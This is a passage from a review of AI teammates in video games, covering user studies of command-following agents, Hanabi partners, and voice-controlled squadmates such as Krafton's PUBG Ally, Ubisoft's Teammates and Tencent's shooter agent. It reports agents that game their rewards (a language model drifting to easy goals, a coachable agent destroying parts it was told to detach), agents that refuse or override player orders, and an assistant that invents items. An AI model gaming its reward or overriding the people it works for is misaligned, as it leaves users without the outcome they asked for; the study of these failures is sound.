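
A single game can mix these. A squadmate might choose its own cover but wait for an order before it attacks.

### One puzzle played four ways

*What Can I Do for You* compares the first three arrangements with playing alone. In its virtual-reality puzzle, the player opens a door by pushing a stone of the right colour onto each of five coloured circles. The AI companion is a character in the same space that can walk to a place or push a stone. In user control mode, the player tells it what to do. In discussion mode, it proposes how to split the work, and once the player agrees, they carry out the plan together. In agent play mode, it pushes all the stones itself and the player has nothing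 to do.

Twenty-four people played all four modes, in varying order. After each one they rated their workload and their experience of the game, which covered eleven qualities such as enjoyment and autonomy. At the end, they said which mode they preferred:

| Mode | Workload (0–20) | Player experience (higher is better) | Preferred by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing alone | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
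| User control | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Discussion | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Agent play | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

Agent play had a significantly lower workload than every other mode but a far worse experience score. Players rated it well below the two interactive modes on enjoyment, autonomy, challenge and immersion. One player said it was more like guidance than a game.

The evidence that help improved the game is weaker. User control scored significantly higher than playing alone, but discussion did not, and the two interactive modes didn't differ significantly on either measure. Discussion saved players some planning, but they had to manage a conversation in which replies took three to five seconds. One player said they could already have finished without the discussion.

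Players even rated the game's sights and sounds lower in agent play, so a general dislike of the mode probably affected all their ratings. The size of the drop on any one quality, such as autonomy, therefore doesn't mean much by itself.

It seems sensible for developers to keep the player involved in both planning and action, at least where these are what make the game fun. But one participant wanted a companion to take over the repetitive daily tasks in the role-playing game *Genshin Impact*, which had drained their enthusiasm for the game. An AI could reasonably do such chores alone if the player asks it to.

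The study can't show how much an AI teammate can do before it becomes domineering, because agent play left the player nothing to do. The result may not hold for a teammate that does 80% of the work. A finer test could use the same puzzle and have the companion push one, two, three or four of the five stones, with or without asking first. The puzzle was also easy enough that several people saw little need to discuss strategy. Each person played only one session of about half an hour, and after a month players might tire of giving orders or come to trust the companion with more.

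### Commands in *Honor of Kings*

The puzzle companion had only two possible actions, so commands were simple to follow. It carried out 46 of 48 correctly in a pilot test. Commands in a fast team game are harder to follow, and some aren't worth following.

Before their work on human gain, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, let people and agents exchange commands in *Honor of Kings*, a battle-arena (MOBA) game. A player drags a signal button to a spot on the map, and the program turns the signal into a place, an action and a time limit, such as "go to the dragon and attack it until it is dead". The map has 144 squares, and the limit is always 20 seconds because people complete about 80% of such plans in that time.

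The agents learned to use commands in three steps:

1. **Predict what a good player would do next.** In recorded games by top players, the program looks 20 seconds ahead to see where each hero went and what it was doing. A network learns to predict this from the current position, which gives each agent plans of its own to follow or send to others.
2. **Carry out a command.** The agent, which starts as Wukong, keeps its normal rewards for playing well and earns a bonus for each step towards the commanded place.
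3. **Choose between commands.** A further network, the selector, estimates how much reward the agent would collect by following each command it has received.

The selector gives double weight to rewards that come after the agent arrives:

$$R=\sum_{\text{on the way}} r_t+2\sum_{\text{after arrival}} r_t$$

Suppose going to the dragon would cost the agent 1 point on the way and earn 4 points there, while clearing a lane would earn 1 point on the way and 2 there. Both add up to 3 points without the extra weight. With it, the dragon is worth −1 + 8 = 7 and the lane 1 + 4 = 5, so the agent goes to the dragon. (The full calculation also counts later commands.)

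In the second step, the size of the bonus determines how obedient the agent is. With a large enough bonus, agents completed nearly 100% of commands, but their win rate fell sharply because some bad commands got them killed. Gao and colleagues settled on a bonus that gave 82% completion, close to the human rate, with no real drop in win rate.

They then had 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, play alongside three kinds of agent without knowing which they had. The opponents were always five agents that ignored commands. The human-agent teams won this share of their games:

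| What the agents did with commands | One top 30% player | One top 1% player | Two top 1% players | Three top 1% players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored them | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Followed one at random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Followed the one the selector chose | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Players liked the agents with a selector best, rating them 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 overall. Agents that ignored commands got 2.5 to 2.7, and agents that obeyed at random got 1.2 to 1.3, even though players thought the random ones responded slightly better. The random agents probably scored lower because they lost so often. Players in the later human-gain study accepted slightly fewer wins, but a fall in win rate from 23% to 5% was evidently too much.

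It is less clear whether the selector's teams won because the agents listened to people. Every 20 seconds, one of these agents also sent a command to a human teammate, and people followed between 73% and 79% of those commands. The agents that ignored commands never sent any. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people following good commands from the AI, which would mean the AI was making more of the team's decisions than before.

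When an agent accepts a player's command, it uses only the location and replaces the requested action with whichever one it rates best there. A player who calls for an attack on the dragon may see the agent arrive and fight someone else instead. This is often sensible, but the player can't tell from the agent's arrival that it has ignored the requested action.

### From spoken orders to styles of play

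A map signal can't express an order such as "stay hidden". *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that accepts written instructions in a battle-royale shooter, where teams fight until one is left. A language model is too slow to control a character directly, so it only sets goals. It reads the instruction and a description of the situation, then fills in some of 68 attributes, such as the character's speed or whether an enemy can see it. A separate policy picks an action five times a second and earns reward as the character gets closer to the goals.

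At first, the two parts worked together poorly because they had been trained separately. For "Get down, stay hidden", the language model's instructions to the character included lying down and not moving, but not staying out of enemies' sight. After the parts were trained together, the instructions included all three.

Joint training also made the language model drift towards easy goals that had little to do with the player's instruction, because it earned reward when the policy completed them. Both were rewarded while the player's order went unfulfilled. Zhai and colleagues dealt with this by periodically resetting the language model to its state before joint training. Their experiments measure how well the agent completes its goals, but not what people think of playing with it.

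Sometimes a player cares more about how a teammate fights than about where it goes. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents at Sony that can change style on request. Each agent's reward is

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\sum_i\theta_i\,r_{\text{style }i}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is for winning and each $\theta_i$ sets how much a style counts, such as fighting at close range or using traps. The agent trains with many different values of $\theta$ and receives the current ones as part of its input, so the player can change them during a fight. A negative value discourages a style.

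In effect, $\theta$ sets how much of the agent's chance of winning the player will give up for obedience. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, and the agent wins 95% of fights with its best weapon but 40% with a spear. If using the spear throughout a fight earns $\theta$ points, the agent switches to it when $\theta$ is above 0.55. In tests with the adventure game *Horizon Forbidden West*, the agent's win rate did fall from nearly 100% to 40% as the researchers increased the weight on close combat. Switching between weapons took about 0.7 seconds on average.

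Obeying the reward isn't always the same as obeying the player. Asked to remove parts from enemy machines, the agent often blew them off with explosives, because a destroyed part earned as much as a detached one. A player who wanted the part would have been annoyed. (The agents also played the heroine themselves, so nobody has yet tested how it feels to coach one as a teammate.)

How players give orders probably matters too. In *F.A.C.U.L* (2025), 24 regular players of the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite* compared companions that take spoken orders with teammates controlled through a command wheel, random human teammates and playing alone. They favoured the spoken-order companions for carrying out commands accurately and working with them efficiently. All of the players had used the system before, so they may have liked it more than newcomers would.

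### An adviser with no character

An AI that only advises can't take a kill or block a doorway. In *LeagueBot*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2026) tested a voice assistant for beginners at *League of Legends*, another battle-arena game. The assistant reads the state of the match, answers questions about what to buy or where to go, and offers encouragement. Thirty-three novices each played one match with it and one without.

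Players found the game less mentally demanding with LeagueBot (4.58, against 5.26 without it) and its physical demands, such as quick reactions, easier to meet (5.50 against 6.08). They also felt less tense (3.61 against 4.08). Their enjoyment and the difficulty they reported in making decisions hardly changed. They won 45% of games with LeagueBot and 55% without it, but with so few matches the difference could easily be chance.

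About half of the players valued being able to ask the AI basic questions without bothering a friend. They also complained that it made up items and that some answers took more than five seconds, which was too long to be useful in a fight.

An early version of the AI started conversations after a silence, which startled people in the middle of fights, so Lee and colleagues made it speak only when spoken to. The early version also left decisions to the player, so when someone asked which of two items to buy, it replied that both were fine. Players found this unhelpful and wanted a clear recommendation. A beginner who doesn't know the items gains little from being left to choose, so an adviser that names one item and explains why may give them more control over their game.

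### Whether a command feels like one's own action

When an AI teammate carries out a player's order, the player may or may not feel that they did it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied this using intentional binding, which is people's tendency to experience the gap between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. Psychologists use this as an indirect measure of the feeling of having caused the effect.

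In the second online experiment, participants pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. The arrow keys let them choose the direction, while the space bar made the computer choose at random. After correcting for the true length of each gap, the researchers found that the 47 people whose answers they analysed underestimated the time between the key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds. Participants did not underestimate the time between the voice and the ghost's movement, even when they had chosen the direction. An earlier experiment with a less meaningful task gave a similar result for the final movement.

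When asked directly, however, people mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it if they had pressed the space bar.

The timing result needs caution because the correction centres the errors near zero across all trials, so if people underestimate one gap, the other will tend to look overestimated. The comparison between the gaps is more reliable than either figure alone. Nobody estimated the whole time from key press to movement, which would be the most direct test of whether people feel they caused the outcome.

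Pressing a key to move a ghost is also very different from leading a squad. But if the result carries over, a player whose AI teammate wins a fight on their orders may later take credit for the win without having felt at the time that they were doing it. Specific orders should at least make it easier to take credit, because "Flank them from the left" leaves more of the decision with the player than "do something".

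Didion and colleagues suggest making people pause and reflect in cases where they should take responsibility for what a computer does on their orders. That could work for a strategic choice between rounds, but a confirmation box during a gunfight would infuriate players.

### When refusing becomes domination

Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI teammates should sometimes disobey, because following every instruction can be counterproductive or unsafe. The nearly obedient *Honor of Kings* agents that walked to their deaths are an example. A player may not have seen the enemies waiting at the dragon, and would presumably be glad if the agent stayed away. The other people on the team would benefit too, since they share any loss.

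But an agent trained to win can't easily distinguish a mistaken order from one with a purpose other than winning. A player might call a teammate to the top of the map to practise a difficult fight, knowing that they will probably lose the game as a result. The selector counts only the game's own rewards, so it would tend to refuse. In an assistance game, the agent would treat the same order as evidence about what the player wants and might follow it.

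The agents also refused commands from less skilled players more often. They followed 73% of commands from the top 1% of players but only 61% from the less skilled group, who followed 72% of one another's. The less skilled players may well have given worse commands, but the people who most needed help still had less influence over their AI teammates than they would have had over human teammates of similar skill.

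The number of refusals isn't enough to identify a domineering agent, because the player may have had little to add. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a maze where a person and a language model each have a character and share the goal of getting either one to the target in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the model can move its own character, ask the person to move and recommend a direction, or leave the move entirely to the person. Four of the researchers played the human part in 480 games.

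Three of the four models could reliably solve the maze alone. These models asked the person to make the first move in 78% to 83% of games when the person's route was two steps shorter, and almost always moved their own character when the routes were equally long. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone. It asked the person to move 60% to 65% of the time, largely regardless of who was closer, so its frequent requests weren't a sign of good teamwork.

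The equal routes are the most interesting case for a game. The team would have lost nothing by letting the person move, provided they followed the shortest path, yet the capable models kept the move for themselves. They had some reason to, since the person could see only part of the maze and might have gone wrong. But a person who always has an equally good route and never gets to use it is just watching, as in agent play. None of the models left the first move to the person without recommending a direction. When routes are equal, an AI teammate could let the player move while barely lowering the score.

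The player's remaining options after a refusal also matter. If an agent declines to attack the dragon, the player can go alone or ask someone else. If it kills the dragon first, stands in the way or takes over the player's controls, it has made the decision for them. In the virtual-reality puzzle, one player complained that the companion had moved a stone into their path while they were pushing another. This was probably an accident, but it interfered with the player more than a refusal to help would have.

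An agent can refuse an order without dominating if it says so, explains why, and lets the player insist. "Three enemies there, I'm staying back" gives the player information they may have missed. If they repeat the order, they have probably considered the risk, and the agent should usually go. On a team with several people, it could check with the others before joining a plan that is likely to lose the match.

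## Voice-controlled teammates in commercial shooters

An AI teammate that can refuse an order in a gunfight and explain why has to hear the order, check the situation and answer within a second or two. Krafton tried to build a teammate this quick in PUBG Ally, which ran as a public beta in *PUBG: Battlegrounds* from 17 June to 1 July 2026. In *PUBG*, players land on an island, search it for weapons and fight until one team is left. In the beta's Ally Duo mode, each team had one person and one AI character, Ella, whom the person chatted with and gave orders to through a microphone.

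NVIDIA, which supplied much of the software, suggests that players might want an AI teammate because they have nobody to play with or would rather learn without pressure from human teammates.

### From a spoken request to an action

PCGamesN's reviewer asked Ella to look out for a suppressor, an attachment that muffles a gun. In their interview with NVIDIA, Krafton's developers described how the system handles a request like this:

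1. A speech recognition model turns the player's words into text.
2. A language model reads the text and decides what it needs to know about the match.
3. It looks this up with tools, small programs that each report one part of the game's data. There are tools for Ally's own condition, the human teammate, nearby items and the fighting. For the suppressor, it would check the nearby items.
4. The tool returns a description in plain text. One that the developers gave as an example includes "HP 78%, inside the safe zone".
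5. The language model produces a reply and, if needed, an action, such as picking up the suppressor.
6. A speech model reads the reply aloud. Meanwhile, a behaviour tree, which is a hand-written hierarchy of rules for controlling a character, carries out the action.

An event in the game can start the same process, so Ally can also speak or act without a request.

The language model never receives the image on the player's screen. If the player says "the guy by the red truck" and no tool's output includes a truck, the model has to guess or ask who the player means.

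### Why shooting doesn't wait for the language model

The behaviour tree also moves, aims and returns fire by itself. Krafton's developers compare it to fast, instinctive human thinking (System 1) and the language model to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

A language model is too slow to aim. If a game updates 60 times a second and the model takes one second to answer, the enemy can move for 60 updates before the answer arrives. The behaviour tree can correct the teammate's aim at every update, so the language model only has to make decisions that hold for longer, such as whether to attack.

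But the two parts can contradict each other. Ally might answer "falling back" when the player tells it to retreat, but if an enemy then steps out, the behaviour tree might make it stay and shoot. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, called keeping speech and action consistent the hardest technical problem. The developers told NVIDIA that they worked hard on deciding which part should handle what, and that automated tests check whether Ally's words match its actions.

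The division also affects how much control the player has. If the behaviour tree makes the teammate shoot at any enemy in range, a player who wants to sneak past can't stop it in time by shouting. The player would have to order it to hold fire beforehand, and the language model would need a way to pass that order to the tree. A teammate can therefore follow voice commands well and still make the most urgent decisions without the player, including many of the important ones in a shooter.

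### Running on the player's graphics card

Krafton first tried larger language models on remote servers, but the network delay and the model's response time together often made replies too slow for talk between squadmates. The developers therefore moved everything onto the player's computer, which removed the network delay and made response times more predictable.

The graphics card also has to draw the game, which leaves little memory for a language model. Ally's model has about 2 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. At the common precision of 16 bits each, they would fill about 4 gigabytes, half the memory of an 8-gigabyte card. Krafton therefore quantised the model, meaning it stored the numbers less precisely. At 4 bits each, for example, they would fill about 1 gigabyte. The finished system runs on 8-gigabyte cards.

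Krafton also saved time by keeping the model's instructions and background as constant as possible and changing only the most relevant facts about the match from one turn to the next. A language model can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuse them as long as that text stays the same.

A model this small has less knowledge and reasons less well than a large one, but testers valued its quick replies. Krafton also reduced the knowledge it needed by limiting the beta to one map, Sanhok, and one mode. The developers sorted items into ones Ally can use, ones it recognises but can't use, and ones that don't exist in this mode. The last group lets Ally tell a player that an item isn't available instead of sending them to look for it.

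### Learning to check before speaking

Krafton trained Ally's language model through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one. Krafton gave the larger model a long description of Sanhok's landmarks, the weapons and what Ally can do. The larger model used it to produce sample answers, including some where it looked up a fact in a reference list of weapons and rules. By imitating these answers, the small model learned to behave as if it had been given the description, without having to process that text in every match.

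For the Korean version, Krafton used A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, according to Inven Global. That is about 260 times as many as Ally's own model.

The teacher also taught Ally to check the game again before making a claim. Suppose a tool reports that Ally has 24 bullets, and after a firefight the player asks whether it needs ammunition. In the teacher's examples, the model calls the tool again, and might find only three left, instead of repeating the earlier count. Ally's instructions also tell it to treat the tools' reports as the only source of truth about the current match.

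This should prevent many false statements, but a small model can still fail to follow a habit it has learned, or check the wrong thing. For example, a tool that lists enemies within 100 metres would correctly list none while the player is looking at one 200 metres away.

Ally remembers the player's name, favourite weapons, usual landing places and notable moments from earlier matches. One tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and in later matches Ally found one without being asked. Testers liked this, but it could annoy a player who had only wanted to try the rifle once, as could collecting ammunition for a weapon the player is just testing.

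### Forty thousand matches in internet cafes

To collect data, Krafton rented entire internet cafes and recruited more than 1,000 *PUBG* players to play with Ally. Inven Global reports about 40,000 matches, while Luo and colleagues, citing the Ally team's September 2026 paper, report nearly 39,000 sessions. By either count, the average tester played with Ally dozens of times.

Krafton repeatedly replaced Ally with improved versions during the tests. This kept the data relevant to the latest version, because people's behaviour depends on their partner. If an early Ally can't find items, players soon stop asking it to, and their recordings contain few of the requests that a better Ally would get.

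The matches also showed Krafton that its idea of a good teammate was wrong. The company had written a formula that combined measurements of Ally's dialogue and actions into one score:

$$Q=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here each $x_i$ is a measurement, such as how often Ally carries out a request, and $w_i$ is how much it counts. Krafton used the formula to predict which versions testers would prefer, but the testers ranked them quite differently. Krafton then released several versions with each update, asked testers to compare them, and adjusted the weights to match what the testers cared about.

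In a made-up example, version A scores 0.9 for its actions and 0.5 for its dialogue, while version B scores 0.6 and 0.7. If dialogue has weight $w$ and actions have weight $1-w$, A's total is $0.9-0.4w$ and B's is $0.6+0.1w$. A company that sets $w$ at 0.3 expects people to prefer A, by 0.78 to 0.63. If testers prefer B, $w$ must be above 0.6, and each further comparison narrows the range of possible weights.

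Changing the weights can't fix every mismatch between the formula and testers' preferences. Suppose testers prefer version C, which scores 0.5 on both measures, to version B. B scores higher on both, so no positive weights can rank C above it. The formula must be missing something the testers care about, perhaps that C leaves them more of the fighting. Krafton's approach is still much better than trusting the original formula, and companies rarely admit that their own measures didn't match their players' preferences. But the new weights reflect the tastes of people who agreed to play many matches with an AI teammate, and someone trying one for the first time may want something else.

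### What players and reviewers thought

Krafton also surveyed players. Luo and colleagues report that, among verified players, those who would recommend Ally outnumbered those who wouldn't by 25.1 percentage points. This is a clear lead, but it doesn't show what share of players would recommend Ally. If everyone chose a side, about 63% would recommend it and 37% wouldn't. If 30% were undecided, the figures would be about 48% and 22%.

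The people who could play the beta also weren't typical *PUBG* players. They needed a compatible GeForce RTX graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, according to tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live, But You Need an RTX GPU*, and they had to want to try an AI partner. People who gave up after one bad match may also have been less likely to fill in a survey. If satisfied players were twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, a survey result of 63% in favour would mean that only about 46% of all the beta's players would recommend Ally.

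The reviews were less favorable. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* was "not impressed so far" at the start of the beta. In PCGamesN's review, Ella marked an enemy and then denied seeing any. Later in the session, Ella reported a care package, a crate of supplies dropped by plane, and then said it had gone. The reviewer asked who had taken it and learned nothing more. When they came over the hill, they found the package untouched. As they went to open it, an enemy shot them in full view of Ella, and Ella told them they were down.

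The design suggests some possible causes. The behaviour tree may have marked the enemy using one set of game data while the language model checked another that covered only closer enemies, in which case both statements would have been correct according to their own data. Or Ella may have relied on an old report without checking again. Krafton could check its logs to see which tools the model called and what they returned. Whatever the cause, a partner that contradicts itself about where the enemies are is dangerous for the player to follow.

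The reviewer also disliked that Ella would only talk about the game and kept describing itself as a *PUBG* encyclopedia with legs. Friends playing together can chat about football between fights. Limiting Ally to *PUBG* probably made it safer and more accurate, but also made it worse company.

The survey and the one reviewer who had a bad session can both be right. Someone who plays many matches can learn which requests Ally handles well and stop making the others, whereas a reviewer who plays for an afternoon runs into the failures first. Many people may also have enjoyed the novelty of talking to a squadmate and might have tired of it within a month.

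The recommendation figure also doesn't compare Ally with another partner or show how much the conversation adds. A player could recommend Ally as better than playing alone and still prefer a human stranger. To measure both, Krafton could give the same players Ally, a silent version with the same behaviour tree, and a human stranger, in random order, and ask the same question about each.

Krafton couldn't answer these questions from the beta's win rates, because Ally Duo matched human-AI pairs against one another. If Krafton doubled Ally's skill, every team would get the better partner, and the average win rate would stay the same.

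Krafton seems more worried about an Ally that plays too well. Two weeks after the beta, Seong Jun-sik, who leads its research on AI for games, told journalists that players dislike bots that are too good, as 곽 (2026) reported in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*. The company was considering a range of skill levels, from a bot that just fills an empty place to one as good as a person. It wanted a humanlike partner that people want to play with, not one that beats them. Seong said the next step was a model that understands images as well as speech. That could help the Ally understand phrases like "the guy by the red truck", though the model would need room on the same graphics card.

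### Ubisoft's Teammates

The French publisher Ubisoft has built a similar system but hasn't offered it to the public. Ubisoft (2025) announced Teammates, a playable experiment, on 21 November 2025. In this first-person shooter, one person infiltrates an enemy base with two AI soldiers, Sofia and Pablo. A third AI, Jaspar, is an assistant with no body.

Sofia and Pablo are controlled much like Ally. Hand-written rules let them shoot, take cover and follow the player, and a language model handles what the rules can't, mainly working out what the player wants. Jaspar runs on a language model alone. It can highlight objects, explain the story and change settings. When a journalist said he was colour-blind, it asked which type and adjusted the picture, according to VGC's *The future of gaming, or 'just a tool'?*.

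Multiplayer.it's *Ubisoft presenta Teammates, uno sparatutto basato sull'intelligenza artificiale* describes an early scene in which the player has no weapon and can win a fight only by telling the AI soldiers Sofia and Pablo where to go and whom to attack. The AI does all the shooting, but the player stays involved because the fight depends on their orders. The scene only works if the soldiers understand those orders, since the player has no other way to help.

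### Getting the delay under two seconds

Ubisoft's early characters took more than three seconds to hear a player, choose an action and speak. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) quotes Maxime Sazadaly, a Ubisoft engineer, as saying that players don't perceive a character that slow as intelligent, even when it does the right thing. A delay can also change what an order means. If a player says "shoot the closest enemy", a different enemy may be closest when the character checks three seconds later.

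The team set a two-second limit on the delay and got it down to 1.5 seconds. It switched to faster models for speech recognition, language and voice. It also removed repeated information from the description of the game world that the language model reads, which had been more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. This made the prompts 30% shorter, so the model could start answering sooner.

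The third change was to stop waiting for complete answers. Suppose speech recognition takes 0.4 seconds, the language model takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first instruction and another 0.8 to finish, and voice generation takes 0.6. If each step waits for the one before it, the character does nothing for 2.3 seconds. Ubisoft instead passes the first instruction to the behaviour tree as soon as it is ready, so the character in this example starts moving after 0.9 seconds. The voice also starts playing before the whole reply is ready. A character that is already running for cover probably seems attentive even if its answer comes a second later.

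Most of this work was for models on remote servers, where the delay also depends on how busy the servers are. At the press demonstration in November 2025, replies sometimes took a couple of seconds. In GamesBeat's *Ubisoft's 'Teammates' demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025), Tommy Thompson, who runs the YouTube channel *AI and Games*, put this down to heavy traffic after the release of Google's Gemini 3. Even if replies are fast on average, a late one is no use to a player in a firefight.

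Ubisoft has since run Teammates entirely on a player's computer, using a language model with 4 billion parameters, twice as many as Ally's. That test used the GeForce RTX 4090 and 5090, which are among the most expensive gaming graphics cards. Krafton could reach far more people because its model was smaller and its game was narrower in scope.

### What testers made of it

GamesBeat's reporter, whose travel Ubisoft paid for, thought Sofia and Pablo felt in many ways like human teammates. Sofia was talkative and quick to act, and Pablo was more reserved. They carried out orders to flank an enemy or set up a defence, but disobeyed orders that would put them at risk.

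Jaspar was less reliable. When asked how to heal, it described health packs on the map, but the demo had no healing. Krafton's list of items that don't exist is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Jaspar also couldn't read some graffiti, because the language model gets information about objects only from descriptions that people write. Writing these descriptions takes a lot of work, and a player can always point at something that nobody has described.

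The characters could place themselves sensibly. Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates* describes footage in which Sofia took account of where the player was looking when told to stand behind a barrel. But the characters mostly seemed too talkative. Besides being irritating, chatter can cover the sound of footsteps in a shooter. Ubisoft was trying out a choice of personalities for Sofia and Pablo, which might let players pick a quieter pair.

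Hundreds of players have tried Teammates in a closed playtest. According to Multiplayer.it, Xavier Manzanares, who leads Ubisoft's work on generative AI in gameplay, said early tests revealed a strong emotional bond with the characters. This is a developer's impression of his own project, and it is little evidence of whether the AI helped anyone play better. Luo and colleagues find that the field of AI in games generally has better shared tests of how well an AI plays than of what people experience.

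Ubisoft never meant to release the demo, but it is investing further in the idea. In November 2026 it set up a subsidiary, Motherbrain, led by the developers of Teammates, to work on characters with memory and other uses of AI during play. The company had cut 1,100 jobs in the previous six months, according to GamesRadar+'s *Down 1,100 staff in 6 months, Ubisoft dumps its money* (2026).

### Tencent's squadmate

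Tencent, which had earlier trained the *Honor of Kings* agents to increase human gain, presented a shooter teammate at a developers' conference in Cologne on 24 August 2026. Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders* describes a similar two-layer design. A slow model reads maps and a written situation report and decides what to do. A fast layer carries out the plan using policies trained by reinforcement learning, whereas Krafton and Ubisoft use hand-written rules.

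The slow model plans a few actions at a time, such as walking to a car and then driving to the safe zone. The fast layer carries out these actions until something important happens, like an enemy appearing, and then the slow model makes a new plan. This saves time because the slow model doesn't have to run at every step.

The agent treats what the player says as advice. It follows a call to retreat when it is badly hurt and the nearby buildings are unsafe. If the player tells it to find a vehicle while it is fighting an exposed enemy at close range, it refuses and keeps fighting.

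Each skill has its own reward. The combat policy earns 1 point for eliminating its opponent and loses 0.01 for every step, so a kill after 20 steps is worth 0.8 points and one after 60 steps only 0.4. The retreat policy, which can't attack, earns 0.01 points for each step it survives and loses 1 point if it dies.

These rewards are simple and probably teach the skills well. But the combat policy trains in fights between two agents, with no partner whose wishes it could take into account, and it learns to finish every fight as fast as possible. If a player wants to take the last shot, only the slow model can restrain the policy, and it may not react in time. A possible remedy, based on the company's own *Honor of Kings* work, is to include the human's achievements in the combat reward too.

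Tencent showed how the agent behaves but reported no results from people playing with it. Jing-Wen Yang, who presented the work, said one of the problems still to solve is making the agent's words, intentions and actions agree, so that players can tell what it is about to do and why.

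## How players judge AI teammates

Players can care more about understanding what a teammate is doing than about the score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which. One partner, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. The other was trained with Other-Play, which shuffles Hanabi's colours so that agents can't build private codes based on them.

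Players' scores didn't differ significantly between the two partners. But when players compared the partners directly, they clearly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which one they preferred, trusted more and understood better.

Players were split on the eighth question, which asked about mental effort. Some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. After it ignored several hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." So a low workload rating can mean that a teammate was easy to work with, or that the player had stopped trying.

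Even some players who did very well with Other-Play disliked it. Three of them reached 24 points out of 25 with it, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of the three had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the other ten, for example on teamwork and on how comfortable they felt, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally decide by recognising familiar situations, which stops working when a partner's moves fit no pattern they know.

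They also point out that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot (a correlation of 0.25) but not with Other-Play (0.19). This is weak support, because the two correlations are nearly the same.

### A larger Hanabi study

The 2021 experiment tested only one agent of each kind, so it couldn't show a general preference for hand-written rules over learning. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, from the same research group, tested eight agents, and each of its 241 participants played with two of them.

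In the 2025 study, SmartBot and Other-Play got similar teamwork ratings. The researchers treat this as agreeing with their 2021 result, but players in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. The difference may come from skill. Two thirds of the 2021 players were experienced, whereas most of the 2025 players came from a general pool of volunteers, so the 2025 group probably included more beginners. The less experienced players in 2021 also rated the two agents about equally.

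Players gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning. This method first trains an agent to act only on what the cards and hints literally reveal. It then trains further versions, each assuming that its partner plays like the version before. Evidently, people can like a learned agent. It may help that this kind starts from the literal meaning of a hint, which any partner can work out.

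An agent's training matters a great deal, though. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, the learned Hanabi agent that students rated poorly had trained with only one partner.

The 2025 researchers also looked for measures that predict how people rate an agent. These are the correlations with the teamwork rating, leaving out an agent that moved at random:

| Measure | Correlation |
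| --- | --- |
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with agents trained separately by the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| How well one player's action predicts the partner's next | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20² = 0.04). Even the best measure accounts for about 11%. The researchers took every measure except the first from games between AIs, so each agent has just one value for it. Those correlations therefore rest on seven agents at most, and one unusual agent could change them a lot. (The one for agents trained separately by the same method rests on only five, because it leaves out the agents with hand-written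 rules.)

The most useful finding for developers may be about moves that look stupid. Players could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI had information showing that the card wouldn't fit. In 13% of the cases where they pressed it after a discard, the AI had information showing that the card was playable. In games between AIs, such moves made up roughly 1% or less of the total for every agent except the random one.

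The researchers estimate that discarding a known playable card 1 percentage point more often is associated with a 26% lower teamwork rating. This extrapolates beyond the data, since the agents compared did this between 0% and 0.5% of the time. Over that range, the predicted drop is about half as large.

An AI teammate that avoids every move that looks foolish may give up some good ones. In a game of Go against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that seemed like a mistake but later proved pivotal. Researchers suggest training an AI teammate not to make such moves, or explaining them to the human beforehand. Explaining seems better where the game allows it, because the team keeps the benefit of the move.

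Players do sometimes prefer the agent that scores highest. In the burrito-cooking study by Yang and colleagues, the three agents averaged 476, 370 and 356 points, and 48 of the 66 people picked the highest-scoring agent as their first choice. The other two got 8 and 10 votes. A lead of more than 100 points is easy to notice. The best scorer may also have been the most considerate, since an agent can do well in this game by anticipating a partner it can't see.

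### A strong shooter or one that stays close

No one can win Hanabi alone, but one good player in a shooter can get most of a team's kills. For *Desirable Behaviors for Companion Bots in First-Person Shooters*, Friedman had 30 students and university staff play a ten-minute round of *Unreal Tournament 2004* with each of two AI teammates, against two of the game's standard bots. Ethan fought with the help of an evolved neural network and was the stronger player. Jude followed hand-written rules for staying near the human and looking after its own health.

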